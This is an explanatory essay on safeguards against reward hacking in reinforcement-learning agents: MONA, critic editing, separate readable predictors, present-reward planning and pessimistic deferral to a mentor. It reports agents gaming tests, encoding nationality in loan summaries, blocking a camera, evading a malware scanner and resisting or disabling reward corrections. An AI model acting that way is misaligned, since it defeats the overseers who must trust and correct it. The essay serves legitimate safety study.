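Suppose the software agent can write thorough tests, which the overseer scores at 0.6, or trivial tests, which the overseer scores at 0.5. Its later code earns a reward of 0.6 with the thorough tests and 1 with the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the later reward to the overseer's score, so it favors the trivial tests, by 1.5 to 1.2. MONA uses only the overseer's score for the tests, so it favors the thorough ones, by 0.6 to 0.5. The overseer must not score the trivial tests higher than the thorough ones, but it does not have to notice that the trivial tests are part of a trick.

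Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to repeat one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

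In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the constructed dataset, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could get an average reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded this by describing the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. MONA reached about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality did not affect its results.

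The third environment was a small grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then get rewarded for pushing in both. Agents learned this trick under ordinary training but not under MONA, which also removed it from an agent that began by always using it. These results were nearly guaranteed, however, because the approval scores came from the exact values of a policy that already behaved as intended.

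### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way cannot learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. If the software agent's overseer values a rewrite at 0.5 when its true value is 0.8, and correctly values the patch at 0.7, the agent will learn to choose the patch. Successful rewrites will not change this, because the training does not use outcomes.

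An agent trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval scores equal an expert's own values, perfect training produces a policy at least as good as the expert's, because the agent picks the action with the highest value at every step, which the expert may not always do. But for current systems they advise against MONA and recommend more monitoring, since people can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

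MONA does not prevent a hack that fits into a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The agent also still has an incentive to impress the overseer within a step. Developers therefore have to make the steps small enough to judge, but smaller steps require more approval scores. With 200 steps per run, 100,000 training runs would need 20 million scores.

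Scores based on outcomes would be easier to automate, but they can bring the hacking back. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary and used the result as approval, the agent again hid the nationality in the summary's tone. An audit that supplied the training signal could fail the same way.

The other option is to train a model to imitate the overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in the environment with the camera. Two simple classifiers predicted the chance of intended behaviour and the chance of hacking, and the difference between them served as the approval score. The results were:

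| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they do not independently confirm its result. The run with learned approval had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had a single run. The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety because, as Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

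A model that predicts how useful a step will be is itself a learned value estimator. It can have the errors that MONA was supposed to avoid, though the agent can exploit them only one step at a time.

### Editing the critic

Some developers may prefer to keep the critic and change what it values. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Herd imagines prompting an advanced system to think about helping people get what they want, then pressing a "set value to max" button that would raise the critic's weights for every concept active at that moment. The aim is to correct the agent's goals directly, instead of rewarding the right behaviour and guessing what the agent learned from it.

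The button also raises the weights of other concepts that are active alongside the intended one. Suppose thinking about helping users activates "users are satisfied" at a strength of 1 and "support tickets are closed" at 0.8, and the edit raises each weight by half its activation. A plan that satisfies users then gains 0.5, and a plan that closes every ticket without helping anyone gains 0.4.

Unless the rewards support the edit, continued training would also undo it, as it would any other wrong value. Engineers could freeze the edited weight, but the feature it applies to may still shift. Herd himself worries that the system's values and representations would shift over time.

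The effect of editing a critic depends on how the agent uses it. In PPO with λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so the edit would not change the average direction of training. The objection that much of an agent's preference lies in the actor is strong in this case. Herd mainly has in mind an agent that plans and uses its critic to evaluate the outcomes it predicts. Editing that critic would immediately change the agent's choices.

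A planner is also the agent most likely to find cases that the edited critic misjudges. Suppose one plan in 1,000 helps nobody but activates "users are satisfied" more strongly than any helpful plan does. An agent that compares ten plans has a 1 percent chance of choosing such a plan. The chance rises to 63 percent for an agent that compares 1,000 plans and 99 percent for one that compares 5,000. Raising the concept's weight makes this worse, because the unhelpful plan gains as much as the helpful ones and other considerations count for less.

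Herd does not claim that editing solves these problems. He says that people would still have to work out what they want and find the right representations in the network. In a reply to a commenter, he said the key question is whether people can reprogram the critic after the rest of the system has learned enough about the world. He reports no experiments on this.

### Separate predictors that people can read

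In a related proposal by Byrnes that does not require editing, developers would divide the reward into parts, train a separate predictor for each, and combine the predictions with a simple formula, such as a weighted average. A person could then see which part makes a plan attractive, even if they do not understand the plan.

Suppose the software agent's reward is 0.6 for satisfied users, 0.3 for passing tests and 0.1 for tidy code. It is considering two plans:

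| Predictor | Weight | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Passing tests | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Tidy code | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Combined value | | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A single critic would output 0.69 for both plans. With separate predictors, an engineer could see that Plan B depends much more on the tests and examine that plan more closely. The predictors' outputs add up to the correct value only if they all evaluate the same policy. If each one instead evaluated a policy that pursued only its own part of the reward, the total could be too high.

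Byrnes calls this "ersatz interpretability" because the predictors predict only what developers chose beforehand. If nobody trained a predictor for edits to the verdict database, the table would not show that Plan B includes such edits.

These predictors handle shifting features better than an edited weight does, because each one keeps learning from its own signal, which can correct it when the features change. But the signal has to keep arriving. Tests run every few minutes, while users' verdicts are rare after release, and a predictor of catastrophic data loss may never receive a training example.

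A planner can defeat a readable predictor as well as an edited one. Byrnes described what he called a "lousy" way to make a system value human flourishing. People would label moments of flourishing in YouTube videos, train a predictor on the labels, and reward the system whenever its thoughts activated that predictor. A reader objected that nobody could tell whether the predictor still worked once the system had become more intelligent, and Byrnes agreed. Searching for high-scoring plans would take the system far from anything in the videos.

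The predictors are safer as a source of warnings than as a training target, because an agent trained to avoid the warnings may learn to make bad plans look good to the predictors. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar danger with a scanner that looks for malicious code. An agent trained to avoid the scanner's alarms might learn to compress the code so that the scanner does not recognise it.

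### Judging plans by the present reward function

Inspecting the critic may reveal that an agent intends to change its reward, but it does not remove the agent's reason to do so. An agent that plans to maximise future reward may rewrite its reward function, because the new function will then determine how much reward it gets. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), analyse an alternative in which the agent judges every predicted future by its current reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 designs for programs that can rewrite all of their own code.

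The planner in the earlier example preferred a 0.8 chance of tampering to a 0.6 chance of honest success. Under this rule, it would do the honest work, because tampering would leave users without a working program, and the present function assigns that future a value of 0.

The agent must therefore be able to apply its present reward function to an imagined future. A test suite might allow this, but the agent cannot ask users to judge a program that does not exist yet. It would need a learned model of their judgments, and its search could exploit that model's errors.

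The method also does not help if the present function measures the wrong thing. If the function reads the verdict database, it gives a full score to a database with a forged 1. The agent therefore still has a reason to falsify the function's input, even though it has no reason to rewrite the function.

The agent may also protect a mistaken reward function. In an example by Everitt and colleagues, an agent gathers rocks and diamonds, and a user can change its reward function. An agent that considers the effects of such a change avoids the user, keeps its initial reward function and gathers rocks. If the user would have told it to gather diamonds, the safeguard has made the mistake permanent.

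They also describe a version that ignores the effect of later changes to its reward. Suppose the software agent expects the company to correct its reward function halfway through a run. By the present function, the run will be worth 0.8 without the correction and 0.4 with it, because the corrected agent will pursue something else. Blocking the correction costs 0.01:

| How the agent plans | Blocks the correction | Allows it |
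|---|---|---|
| Takes the correction into account | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Ignores the correction | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The second agent allows the correction because it plans as though it would keep pursuing the present reward anyway. But it has no reason to protect the company's ability to correct it, and it would disable the update system if doing so saved 0.01 of effort. It may also start work that it will abandon after the correction, because it doesn't plan for its reward to change.

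### Deferring to a person

An agent could also hand over decisions that it does not understand well enough. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter develop an idealised version in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent considers many possible explanations of how the world works, keeps the plausible ones, and chooses the policy whose worst result across those explanations is best. It can also let a mentor, such as a human expert, act in its place.

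Suppose three explanations remain plausible to the software agent, and they give these chances of success:

| Action | First explanation | Second | Third | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade all libraries | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Patch | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The agent chooses the patch, although the upgrade does better under two of the three explanations. If the patch also had a worst case of 0.1, the agent could ask a programmer to take over. The programmer's actions would then give the agent new evidence about which explanations are right.

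Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They also prove that it avoids causing unprecedented events, with a probability that designers can make as high as they like. Designers do not have to list the bad events in advance. If nobody has ever forged an entry in the verdict database, the agent would avoid doing so because it would be new.

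This has a drawback similar to MONA's, because a useful discovery can be unprecedented too. The protection also depends on how safe the precedents are. If the mentor once deleted users' data to save space, another deletion may not count as a new kind of event.

The proof also relies on the strong assumptions that one of the agent's explanations describes the world correctly and that the agent is pessimistic enough to keep that explanation in the set. In the example, the safeguard fails if all three explanations are too optimistic about the upgrade. Lowering an estimate when several critics disagree has the same weakness, since critics trained on the same logs can share an error.

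*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* offers no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. The calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of explanations, so developers would have to use an approximation, which the proof does not cover. The mentor must also be available and know what to do. If the programmer also cannot predict the result of the upgrade, they would at best help the agent avoid it.

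### Correcting the reward of a running agent

Even a carefully chosen reward may turn out to be wrong after release. With Byrnes's separate predictors, operators could change the weights in the formula while the agent is running. If the software agent relied too much on tests, operators could lower the weight on tests from 0.3 to 0.1, and the agent's next plan would reflect the change. An agent that learned its behaviour without planning, like DQN, would change only gradually through further training.

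Byrnes compares this to steering a car, where the wheels have to respond immediately. He says he has no good plan for using it, partly because it is much harder to tell where an agent is heading than where a car is heading.

The agent may also want to control the steering itself. If it foresees that new weights would make it give up a long-term goal, preventing the change helps it reach that goal. A reader argued to Byrnes that an agent would have a motive to resist such a change even if it had never experienced one. A game-playing agent avoids a new enemy that could defeat it, though it has never lost to that enemy, because it already values winning. By the same reasoning, the agent would resist most changes to its reward and welcome only those that served its existing goals. Byrnes agreed that an agent with preferences about future outcomes would want to control the weights, other things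 being equal.

This argument applies to an agent that learns from reward only if the agent foresees the correction, cares about what happens afterwards and can interfere. If the company changes the reward between runs, and the software agent's goals concern only the current run, the agent gains nothing by resisting. An agent that manages a project for two years is more likely to meet all three conditions.

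One response is to build an agent that ignores later changes to its reward, as in Everitt and colleagues' second version. Another is MONA, which rewards the agent in training for blocking a later correction only if the overseer approves of the step that blocks it. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes only an incentive created by reinforcement learning. A model may have acquired long-term goals in other ways, such as from its training text.

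A third reply follows from the limit in Byrnes's concession. In his account, an agent can value a way of acting as well as an outcome, so it could come to value leaving the controls to its operators. In the example above, this value would have to outweigh the 0.39 that the agent gains by blocking the correction. The value would also depend on another learned predictor, and a planner might find a form of resistance that the predictor does not recognise. Operators can reduce this risk by keeping the controls out of the agent's reach, though the agent might still persuade the operators not to use them.

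### Which safeguard addresses which failure

No experiment has tested these safeguards together. The table matches each failure with the safeguards that address it most directly:

| Failure | Safeguard | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are wrong or out of date | Repeated outcome audits | Slow or expensive outcomes |
| The agent finds actions that the critic overrates | Audits of the highest estimates, deferral, conservative estimates | Errors that all models or critics share |
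| The reward leaves out part of the goal | Audits by a separate standard; MONA for hacks that take several steps | Single-step hacks, errors by the overseer |
| The critic learned a proxy | Audits where proxy and goal come apart, separate predictors | Situations and questions that nobody thought of |
| The agent rewrites its reward function | Judging plans by the present function | A present function that is already wrong |
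| The agent falsifies what the reward function reads | Deferral before unprecedented actions; MONA if it takes several steps | Harmful precedents, tampering in a single step |
| The agent resists correction | Ignoring later changes to the reward, MONA | Accidental damage to the controls, goals learned elsewhere |
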